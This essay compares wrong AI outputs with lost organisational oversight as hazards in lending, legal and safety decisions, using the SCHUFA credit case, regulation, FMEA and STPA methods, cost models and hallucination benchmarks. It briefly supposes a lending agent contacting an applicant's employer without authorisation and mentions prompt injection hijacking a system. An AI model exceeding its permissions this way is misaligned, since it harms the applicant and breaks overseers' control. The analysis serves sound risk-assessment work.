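# Which hazards dominate when AI informs legal, financial and safety decisions

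## The two hazards and what it means for one to dominate

Banks, courts, hospitals and government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to inform decisions about people. The systems supply scores, forecasts, legal research and recommendations, and a person or another program then grants the loan, files the brief, stops the benefit or brakes the car. These decisions can go wrong because the system's output is wrong. They can also go wrong because the organisation no longer knows what the system does, or can no longer correct it. People who study or sell these systems disagree about which hazard matters more, partly because "matters more" can mean several things.

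### A refused loan, from data to appeal

Some time before October 2018, a lender rejected a loan application from a woman known in court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. The facts come from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The path begins with data, here the personal records SCHUFA held on OQ, some of which she alleged were incorrect. The company uses such records to compute a score, which is the output. The score assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. This statistical technique is much older than today's language models, but a machine-learned score would sit at the same point in the path. The output went to the lender. A reviewer, a person who checks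 an individual output before it takes effect, could have intervened at that point, but the judgment's account of the dispute doesn't mention one. The decision was a refusal, and its effect was that OQ got no loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase the entries she disputed. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred a question of law to the CJEU. The CJEU answered in December 2023, about three and a half years after the commissioner rejected her complaint.

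A wrong output enters this path early. It may be wrong because the record is false or because the group predicts the individual poorly. The error is hard to detect afterwards, because a person who didn't receive the loan had no chance to repay it.

Lost oversight becomes a hazard when SCHUFA passes the score to the lender, which then takes on responsibility for a result it cannot explain. The Wiesbaden court saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no further explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. According to a legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on a finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and so treated the score itself as a decision.

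A later Austrian case shows that a good score does not guarantee a good decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. A more accurate score would not obviously have prevented the problem.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a similar chain for AI systems in general, from source data through recommendation, decision and action to effect and feedback. It emphasizes that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are different. These terms are the paper's own, but the distinction matters a good deal for AI agents, systems that take actions through other software, such as sending a payment. An agent can pass through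 all four stages with no person in between.

### What the terms cover

Harm is a loss of money, health, liberty or a right. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk the same way but defines an "AI hazard" as a potentially harmful event and an "AI incident" as one in which harm occurred. A condition is the better unit here because a fault such as a miswired data feed can sit in a lender's system for months before anyone could identify an event.

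A consequential decision is one with a serious effect on someone's rights, money, health or safety. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, defines the term more narrowly, as a decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. That list leaves out court filings and driving, where mistakes can also do serious harm. OQ's score would easily have met the law's requirement that an automated output "materially influences" the decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

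Output accuracy is whether a system's statement, score or prediction is correct for the case in hand. This is simple to judge for a legal citation, since the cited case either exists or does not. Probabilities are harder to judge because one default does not refute a forecast of 90% repayment, but one can still ask whether the inputs were true and whether about 90% of people given that forecast repay.

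Organisational oversight is an organisation's ability to know what its AI systems do, notice changes, assign responsibility, and correct or stop them. It is easy to confuse with review, but Colorado's recent legislation separates the two. The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" by what it requires of the reviewer, who must have authority to override the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not default to it. After an adverse outcome, the consumer can request such a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the correction of false personal data, but the law does not oblige anyone to correct the score.

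All of that concerns one case at a time. The state's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring organisations to manage the risks of their high-risk systems. The law firm Constangy, in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, describes the change as replacing a broad governance framework with notice, recordkeeping and human review. Some organisation-level duties remain. Developers must tell their customers about material updates, and both developers and customers must keep records for three years. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

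The difference affects which checks will catch a fault. Suppose a software update pushes a lender's refusal rate from 10% to 30%. A conscientious reviewer with forty files may find each refusal plausible, because each file contains something that could justify it. The fault shows up in the overall refusal rate, so somebody has to monitor that rate. Conversely, an organisation can have excellent dashboards and named owners for every system and still send one applicant a refusal based on another person's debts.

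### Three meanings of "dominate"

Saying that one hazard dominates may mean that it occurs more often, that removing it would prevent more expected harm, or that it causes the worst outcomes. These three can differ widely, as the example of a hypothetical lender shows.

The lender scores 100,000 applicants over 50 working weeks each year, and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant €500. In an ordinary year the score, even after review, leads to 1,000 wrongful refusals, which cost applicants €500,000. In one year out of ten, a supplier also changes a data field without telling anyone, and the resulting scores lead the lender to wrongly refuse a further fifth of all applicants. Nobody tracks the refusal rate, so the fault lasts all year and affects 20,000 people, who lose a total of €10 million, or €1 million a year when averaged over ten years. A lender that tracked the rate would have found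 the fault within a week, after 400 wrongful refusals that cost applicants €200,000.

Ordinary wrong outputs dominate by frequency, since they happen every week and the supplier's undetected fault comes once a decade, but lost oversight dominates by worst outcome, at twenty to one. Lost oversight also leads in expected harm, though by less, because tracking the refusal rate would save an average of €980,000 a year and eliminating the ordinary errors would save €500,000. If the fault came once in thirty years, tracking would save only about €327,000 a year and ordinary errors would lead. The ranking changes when the fault comes roughly once in twenty years, and few lenders could say whether theirs is more or less frequent than that. More elaborate formulas for ranking hazards also depend on this frequency.

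A score that never went wrong would also have saved the €980,000, because the outputs were wrong throughout the bad year. Someone who counts every wrong output can therefore attribute the whole expected loss of €1.5 million a year to inaccuracy, while someone who counts failed controls can attribute about two-thirds of it to poor oversight. Both are right, but their counts overlap, so the shares add up to more than the total. The comparison is useful only between actions someone could take, such as buying a better model or hiring a person to watch the refusal rate.

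### Who holds which position

People more often assume than argue that wrong output is the main danger. Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich criticize this assumption in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026). They object that discussion of AI safety concentrates on visible failures, above all on whether a model produces a harmful response.

There is good evidence for the assumption, though. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat unreliability, including fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice, as a main category of risk. They found that systems had generally become more reliable during 2025, but that no combination of methods delivered the reliability that critical domains require. On this view, reviewers, audits and appeals are ways to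 cope with unreliable systems, and the best remedy is to make the systems themselves more reliable.

Francesca Rossi, who leads work on responsible AI and AI governance at IBM, takes the opposite view. In an interview that IBM (2026) published about the same report, Rossi called AI safety "no longer mainly a model issue" and said the problem lies in systems and how they are deployed. AI systems now trigger processes, draw on company data and interact with one another, and Rossi says failures tend to arise between components rather than inside a single model. Human oversight does not solve this if the person responsible is overloaded or lacks the right information, because oversight then "becomes symbolic". The argument is plausible, but Rossi gives no figures to support it in the interview.

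IBM's article also opens by attributing to the report a version of this view, that the most pressing risks may come from the systems companies build around models. The report's executive summary does not make this comparison. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks without ranking them. IBM describes a shift from last year's concern with hallucinations (invented content presented as fact) and bias to what happens after deployment. But Bengio and colleagues say the coverage changed because they limited this edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, which left bias to other assessments. Hallucination still heads their list of reliability failures.

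Parts of the report support Rossi's case. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene, that errors can spread from one agent to another, and that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. These are reasons to monitor systems after deployment, but they do not amount to a finding that oversight matters more than accuracy, and the first two appear in the chapter on reliability. In a passage about what the report underplays, Rossi told IBM that the organisational side of safety is underrepresented, which seems inconsistent with the claim that the report made it the headline. IBM also sells AI governance software, which the page advertises. Rossi may still be right, but the claim has to rest on Rossi's own reasoning rather than the authority of the hundred experts.

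Kasneci and Kasneci make a fuller case for looking at the surrounding system. They worry most about failures that "degrade correction", which produce errors and also weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. Users learn to stop checking a tool that is usually right, so they miss its failures. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer signs off without the time, evidence or authority to disagree. They ask separately whether the institution can still audit, override, assign responsibility and learn from incidents. They acknowledge that their paper is a perspective and not a study of how common such failures are, so it explains how lost oversight could come to dominate but does not show that it does.

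Their standard for a safe system is that its errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. This is close to a third view, that the two hazards cannot be separated because oversight exists largely to catch errors. Oversight would have little to catch if outputs were always right, and accuracy would matter much less if every error were caught in time. The double counting in the lender example illustrates this view with numbers.

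It is persuasive up to a point, but oversight has other purposes. OQ wanted to know why she had been marked down, and a perfectly accurate score would not have told her. Some errors also do their harm before any organisation could respond, as may happen when a car misreads the road. The two hazards are intertwined mainly in the many cases where an error takes effect slowly enough for someone to stop it. The remedy then depends largely on whether the errors in a given sector are scattered mistakes, each different, or one fault repeated thousands of times. Scattered mistakes call for better outputs and better reviewers, whereas a repeated fault calls for an organisation that notices patterns.

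There are other candidates too. An attacker can hijack an otherwise reliable AI system with instructions hidden in a document, criminals can use a system that works as designed, and a lending model can be accurate on average and still discriminate. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest Operations had failed to mitigate the risk of its AI underwriting models harming non-white and non-citizen consumers. According to the National Law Review's summary, the allegations included a lack of appropriate oversight of both the models and the staff's overrides. The settlement requires the company to maintain a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

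## How hazards are found and ranked

A lender has to identify its hazards before it can judge whether wrong scores or lost oversight does more harm. General standards and laws mostly help it choose which systems to examine. Engineering methods identify particular faults, but analysts who apply different methods to the same credit model can produce different lists, so the hazard that seems to dominate can depend on the method.

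### What standards and laws draw attention to

The most general guide is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO presents the current edition, from 2018, as suitable for any organisation, any type of risk and decisions at every level. An organisation that follows it identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates which ones matter, treats those and keeps monitoring the result. ISO is preparing a third edition and opened a ballot on a committee draft in January 2026.

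ISO 31000, which is not specific to AI, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. It shapes a search for hazards mainly through this definition. A lender's main objective is usually profit. A wrongful refusal costs the lender the margin on one loan, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The error will therefore look minor in the lender's records unless fair treatment of applicants is also one of its objectives.

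The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance written specifically for AI. It applies to all sectors, and NIST is revising it. The framework has four functions. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking it, and "manage" means acting on the results. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies across the other three.

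NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers both hazards in its list of outcomes. For output accuracy, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable. For organisational oversight, they should keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who is responsible for what, monitor systems in production and plan for failures in a supplier's data or model. The "govern" function alone has 19 outcomes, while validity and reliability share one of the 13 tests of trustworthiness. This difference probably shows only that running an organisation involves more separate tasks than testing a model, not that oversight matters more.

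NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept and explains why risk is hard to measure. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the company that develops a system may use different metrics from the company that deploys it. Organisations also need a human baseline, which is difficult to establish because people and AI systems do the same task differently. Without this baseline, a lender cannot tell whether an AI system's 2% error rate is better or worse than its loan officers' previous rate.

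The EU's AI Act is binding and lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III also covers recruitment, pricing in life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

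The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for the products in Annex I is now 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025.

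Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the date these obligations apply to it stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 after the rules begin. The model's performance may drift, or change over time, because the data or the model changes. A shift in the data alone, even one caused by a large change in the economy, would probably not bring the model under the rules, because its design would be the same.

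The European Union also names the AI-specific risks that the AI Act's high-risk requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These are all properties of a system. An organisation forgetting that it is running a model is a different kind of problem, which the Act addresses mainly through its duties on quality management and human oversight.

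A lender cannot tell from any of this which failure to fix first. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act only sorts uses into broad tiers and that NIST only describes functions. An engineer cannot use either to judge whether hallucination in a chatbot is more dangerous than drift in a recommender. They propose a composite score that multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts for context, governance and uncertainty. It covers 29 groups of technical vulnerability, drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents.

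There is a good case against a universal hazard score. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) declined to rank the risks they identified, because a risk that is irrelevant in one organisation may be critical in another. They also considered attempts to quantify AI risk immature and prone to error, and warned that organisations have incentives to underestimate it. These objections apply most strongly to a single ranking for everyone. A lender can still compare the hazards of one credit model, as long as it shows where the numbers came from.

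### Influence and consequence

A simple grid can help an organisation decide which systems deserve the most scrutiny. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) presents one that plots a system's influence on a decision against the consequence of getting that decision wrong. The grid adapts a 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices.

| Influence on the decision | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
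|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

Influence is how much weight the output carries relative to other evidence. Consequence depends on how severe and how likely the harm would be, and whether someone would detect the error in time. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate AI loan approval high on both, so its overall risk is high. They recommend that a loan officer or risk manager hold final authority over each decision and be able to pause the system if it shows systematic bias. Software that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, and they would let it run on its own while people watch for anomalies.

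The grid is quick to use, and it sensibly ties risk to how a model is used. The same language model can be harmless when it drafts a newsletter and dangerous when it recommends a drug dose. But the grid gives the whole loan system one rating, so it cannot show whether a wrong score or a forgotten update is the bigger problem.

Influence is also easy to misjudge. In OQ's case, the score's influence would have been rated low based on SCHUFA's account of its own role, although a poor score nearly always led to refusal. Influence can grow without anyone deciding that it should. If loan officers gradually stop questioning a score, the system's influence rises from medium to high but is still recorded as medium.

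An organisation that trusts its reviewers to catch errors will rate the consequence of an error lower, and the lower rating justifies less oversight. If the reviewers are worse than it thinks, it has reduced oversight where it is needed. Some decisions also leave no time for human review. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or authority for collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles, but a driver who had to approve emergency braking would often be too late.

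### Failure modes in a credit model

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a more detailed method that engineers have used since the 1940s, first on military technology. The analyst breaks a system into components or steps and asks how each could fail and what would follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says each failure is then scored on severity, likelihood and chance of detection. Analysts commonly use a scale of 1 to 10 for each, with a detection score of 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

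An analyst at a lender might produce the following table. All the scores are illustrative.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model underrates applicants with short credit histories | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
| Credit file includes another person's debt | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
| Supplier changes a data field and the model misreads it | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
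| Approval letter quotes a slightly wrong interest rate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

The last two failures should not tie at 60, because the misread field could lead to thousands of wrongful refusals, while the wrong interest rate leads to an apology and a corrected letter.

The tie arises because the scores are ranks but are multiplied as if they were quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a 9, but not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Suppose severity 10 stands for a loss of $10 million and severity 3 for a loss of $1,000. Suppose also that occurrence 2 means once in ten years and occurrence 4 means once a month, and that a fifth of failures go undetected at a detection score of 3 and half at a score of 5. The misread field then costs an average of $200,000 a year, about 33 times as much as the wrong interest rate at $6,000, yet both have the same score in the table. An analyst can reduce the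 problem by looking at severity separately, or avoid it by estimating the quantities directly.

The analyst gave the misread field a detection score of 3 because a sudden jump in refusals would show up in the lender's weekly report on refusal rates. This assumes that somebody reads the report. If nobody does, the score should be perhaps 9, which raises the product from 60 to 180. Lost oversight triples the product but has no row of its own. It appears only as a detail of another failure, so an analyst who assumes that the existing checks work could easily miss it.

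### Who controls the credit model

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems, where an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, maps who controls what, identifies control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could happen.

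For the lender, the losses would include wrongful refusals and loans that borrowers cannot repay. The map can follow the chain of authority that Caetano and colleagues describe for organisations that make decisions with AI. The board sets a strategy, managers turn it into business objectives, developers encode the objectives, and the automated system applies the resulting rules to customers. A risk and compliance team checks the business, and internal auditors report to the board. The data supplier belongs on the map too, because it can change what the model receives. Information such as refusal rates, reviewers' corrections, complaints and missed repayments also has to come back up the chain.

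Caetano and colleagues describe gaps both in conveying a lender's objectives to a system and in auditing its decisions. Managers may not state their objectives precisely enough for a machine, and developers may misunderstand them because they don't know the lending business. Auditors may be unable to read machine-generated rules, or may find no record of why the system refused someone.

STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. The risk manager's power to suspend the credit model can illustrate all of them:

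- The manager fails to suspend the model when it is necessary. The refusal rate triples after a supplier's update and the model keeps running.
- The manager suspends it when doing so causes harm. After a false alarm, the lender goes back to an older scorecard that makes more mistakes.
- The manager suspends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example nine months after the update, or before staff have another way to process applications.
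- The suspension ends too soon or goes on too long. The manager lifts it before the supplier has corrected the data.

A lender's model can keep issuing wrong refusals after a harmful update even though nothing has broken. The model may calculate exactly what it learned to calculate, and the supplier may have announced the change in an email to someone who has since left the lender. The refusals continue because the person who could suspend the model never received the information that would have prompted them to do so.

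The analysis also depends on the type of AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that the same step can require different considerations for an interpretable linear model, a learning agent and a generative model. A developer can read the weights in a linear credit score and see what an update changed. If the lender uses a generative model to summarize applications, an update may alter the summaries in ways nobody can list in advance, so the map needs more feedback from actual use.

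There is some evidence that STPA finds real problems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in the company's systems. Google itself estimated, with hindsight, that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for a lender, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services and doesn't show that STPA would have done better than FMEA.

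### Does the method shape the answer?

FMEA roughly starts from wrong outputs and STPA from lost control, although what they find does not always divide this way. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) presents FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and contrasts it with STPA, which does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood. The lender's two analyses fit this pattern. Every row of the FMEA table concerns a faulty file, score, data field or letter, while every item in the STPA list concerns a manager who acts wrongly or not at all.

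But the pattern depends partly on what the analyst chose to examine. FMEA can also cover the steps of a process, and one step could be "check the refusal rate every Monday". The failure mode of that step is that nobody checks, so lost oversight would get its own row and score. STPA can also find wrong outputs, because refusing a loan is a control action, and refusing one to a creditworthy applicant is an unsafe control action.

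*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) is a rare study that applies both FMEA and STPA to the same system. It uses each method at three different scopes to analyse the development of a text-to-image system, and warns that results can differ drastically with the scope. A single researcher led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that researcher's judgement, or from what they had learned in earlier rounds.

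The hazards found with STPA also seem to depend heavily on the scope of the analysis. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with DeepSTPA, which adds control actions during development and inside the machine-learning functions. Analysts using the standard method identified only some of the hazards, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took more time. For the lender, an STPA covering only the daily use of the credit model could miss a bad choice of training data.

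The method influences which hazards an analysis finds, but the boundary of the analysis may influence this just as much. The more important difference between the methods is that FMEA produces numbers an organisation can sort, while STPA produces a list of scenarios without likelihoods. A lender that sends its board the ten highest FMEA scores will tend to report hazards involving wrong outputs, because those are the ones FMEA lists and scores. Scenarios in which someone fails to suspend a model may be just as serious, but they have no scores to rank them by.

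Few organisations may have faced this problem yet. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that Rismani and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 and found that both methods could in principle help with risk assessment. It was unclear whether anyone had used them.

### A price for each hazard

To compare a wrong score with a failure to suspend the model, a lender has to estimate how often each happens and what it costs. For errors in ordinary operation, the calculation is:

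annual harm = decisions × error rate × share missed by reviewers × cost per missed error

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and measured error and detection rates vary widely between tasks. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year with the help of a credit model. The model is wrong in 2% of them, reviewers miss 40% of the errors, and each missed error costs someone $500. Reviewers then miss 800 of the 2,000 errors, which causes $400,000 of harm a year.

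Now suppose an unnoticed change to the model raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. The additional errors would cost $1.6 million over a full year. They would cost $1.2 million if the lender took nine months to discover the change, and about $31,000 if it found the change within a week. In this example, the size of the loss depends almost entirely on time to discovery, meaning how long a fault runs before the organisation notices it. The rules that require banks to list, test and monitor their models exist partly to shorten this time.

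The ranking then depends on how often such changes happen. If a change that runs for nine months has a one-in-three chance of happening each year, its expected harm is $400,000, the same as that of ordinary errors. Lost oversight does more expected harm than ordinary errors only if such changes are more frequent than that.

The number of decisions, the share that reviewers miss and the cost per error do not affect this tie, because they multiply both amounts equally and cancel out. Dividing the ordinary error rate of 2% by the extra 8 percentage points multiplied by three-quarters of a year gives one in three. A lender can therefore compare the two hazards without knowing what a wrongful refusal costs, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

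This holds only if the new errors are as easy to catch and as costly as the old ones. If they are more convincing and reviewers miss 80% of them, the nine months cost $2.4 million, and the hazards rank equally when the chance of such a change is one in six. Better models shift the balance in the same direction. If the ordinary error rate is 0.5% and a change still raises it to 10%, the hazards rank equally when that chance is about one in fourteen. A lender that buys a more accurate model therefore has more reason to worry about failing to notice a change, unless the new model is also less vulnerable to such changes.

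### Why the two amounts are not independent

The entire $1.2 million comes from wrong outputs that reviewers missed. In this example, lost oversight causes harm by letting those errors continue for nine months instead of a week, and it affects the calculation only through that longer duration.

Some improvements therefore reduce both amounts. With the one-in-three chance, the lender's total expected harm is $800,000 a year. Halving the ordinary error rate to 1% would save $200,000 if the faulty change still added 8 percentage points. Monitoring that finds the change within a week would save about $390,000. Halving the share of errors that reviewers miss would save $400,000, because it halves the harm in both good and bad years. In this example, better review saves slightly more than better monitoring, although review is not part of the model and is only partly a matter of organisational oversight.

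Reviewers' corrections can also reveal a faulty change. When 2% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they make about 23 corrections a week. After the change they would make about 115. Anyone counting the corrections would see the problem quickly, so a nine-month delay means that nobody was counting or that reviewers had stopped catching the new errors. Weak oversight probably also makes a faulty change more likely, because a lender that doesn't monitor its model is less likely to test a supplier's update before accepting it.

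### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether errors are scattered or shared. If each of the 100,000 decisions has its own separate 2% chance of being wrong, the lender will have between about 1,850 and 2,150 errors almost every year. If instead all the errors come from one fault, which appears in one year out of ten and affects 20% of decisions, the average harm is still $400,000 a year, but it all occurs in the year of the fault, as $4 million. A lender that can compensate 800 people every year might be unable to compensate 8,000 at once. Errors can also be shared between organisations. When several lenders use the same faulty score, an applicant wrongly refused by one cannot simply go to another.

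The $500 cost is also an average, and some harms have no sensible price. One refused applicant may get a loan elsewhere the next day, while another loses a home. OQ wanted an explanation of her score, and the formula would give that no value if the score was correct. In the *AI RMF Core*, NIST asks organisations to document the non-monetary costs of AI errors for this reason, but a written description is easy to overlook beside a dollar figure. The problem is more serious outside lending. Analysts can put a price on a wrongful detention or a missed cancer diagnosis, but people who disagree about the price will also disagree about the ranking.

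The formula also counts only the decisions that the lender knows about. If a department uses an AI tool that is missing from the inventory, wrong decisions made with it add nothing to the total. The calculated harm is then too low because the lender has lost oversight, which the calculation should help to measure.

AI agents widen this gap because they can do harm without making a wrong prediction. Suppose the lender lets an agent collect missing documents from applicants. The agent emails an applicant's employer to confirm her salary, without authorization to contact third parties, and the employer learns that she is in debt. Her credit score may be accurate, and no reviewer has missed an error in it. To include such cases, the lender would need a record of the agent's actions, from which it could estimate how many actions the agent takes, how often it exceeds its permissions and how much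 harm each breach does.

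## How AI outputs go wrong and how often

The lender's calculation used one error rate for everything, but AI systems make several kinds of error, with different causes. A language model that summarizes a loan application can make up an employer, whereas a scoring model can only misjudge the applicant, sometimes badly. Anyone can check the summary against the application, but the lender has to wait to see whether the applicant repays before it can check the score.

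### Errors in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and likely text is not always true. It can therefore invent facts, such as legal citations. A citation has a regular form, with party names, a volume number, a court and a year, so a model that has processed thousands of them can write one that fits the form but matches no case.

The way developers test models probably encourages this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones. A model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that admits ignorance, and further training reinforces the guessing.

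Developers of legal tools reduce fabrication by having the model search a database and cite what it finds. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* identifies this as the main difference between the newest legal products and the general chatbots behind many invented court citations. But a tool that retrieves a real case can still misdescribe it. It may report the losing side's argument as the ruling, or apply one state's rule in another. A reviewer who only confirms that the case exists will miss these errors.

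Omissions are even harder to notice. A lease summary can be true in every sentence and still leave out the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early. This can happen when relevant facts are scattered through a long file, or when the model stops searching once it has a plausible answer. Newer models do not always do better. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on questions about software code because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

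A model can use ordinary software for arithmetic, so calculation errors now often come from the figures it enters. When working out a company's debt, a model might read last year's column, count one loan twice, or add a figure in thousands to one in millions, and the total would be wrong even though the software added correctly.

### Errors in predictive scores

A scoring model learns how past applicants' data related to what they later did, and applies that relationship to new people. Some of its errors are unavoidable. If 100 applicants have identical data and ten of them will default, no model can identify those ten from that data. Other errors have causes the lender could remove, such as a false record or a poorly chosen target. For example, a model that predicts missed payments in the first year may be a poor guide to whether a borrower can afford a ten-year loan.

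Scores also go wrong when cases differ from the model's training data. Suppose a lender trains a model on salaried employees and then uses it for self-employed applicants, whose income varies from month to month. The model still returns a number, and nothing on the loan officer's screen shows that it is less reliable. The mismatch can also develop after deployment, as the applicants or the economy change.

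Companies that build on a model someone else trained may be especially exposed to this. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 developers of AI-based software and a survey of 86. The developers knew about possible failures but often did too little about them when preparing a project and selecting a model, and poor documentation made the work harder. A developer who doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't tell which customers the data doesn't cover.

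A model that predicts which loan applicants will default can flag someone who would have repaid (a false positive) or miss someone who will default (a false negative). If the lender sets a stricter cutoff, it rejects more future defaulters but also more people who would have repaid.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a calibrated model gives a group of applicants a 6% chance of default, about 6% of them will default. Suppose a lender earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,000 on a default. Lending is then profitable on average only when the chance of default is below about 9%. If the model predicts 6% for a group whose true rate is 12%, the lender expects to gain €170 per loan but loses €160 on average.

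However, a well-calibrated model can still fail to separate good risks from bad ones. If 5% of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 5% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give a lender no basis for choosing between applicants.

### Why most alarms can be false

A system that looks for something rare can be right about most cases but wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose an insurer screens 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, with a test that flags 95% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest ones (its specificity). The test would flag 95 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones.

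The test flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent claims and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flags are right:

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 16%

The supplier could truthfully call this test 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly. A program that cleared every claim would be 99% accurate but catch no fraud.

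The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of claims that are fraudulent. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same test would produce 950 correct flags and 450 false alarms, so 68% of its flags would be right. At the original 1%, the insurer would need a specificity of about 99% for half the flags to be right. A supplier's trial can therefore mislead a buyer if half the claims in the test sample were fraudulent.

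If the insurer refuses every flagged claim, it wrongs 495 honest customers to stop 95 dishonest ones. But if an investigator looks into each flagged claim first, the flags are quite useful, because fraud is 16 times as common among flagged claims as among all claims. Clinical alarms for rare conditions raise the same problem.

### How often language models guess

A language model can decline to answer, and AA-Omniscience measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead. Jackson and Keating's team at Artificial Analysis built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and business. Each question has one short answer. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

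Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. On the new version, its "hallucination rate" among leading models ranges from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These are not shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

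The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, so the denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it was wrong only 10% of the time.

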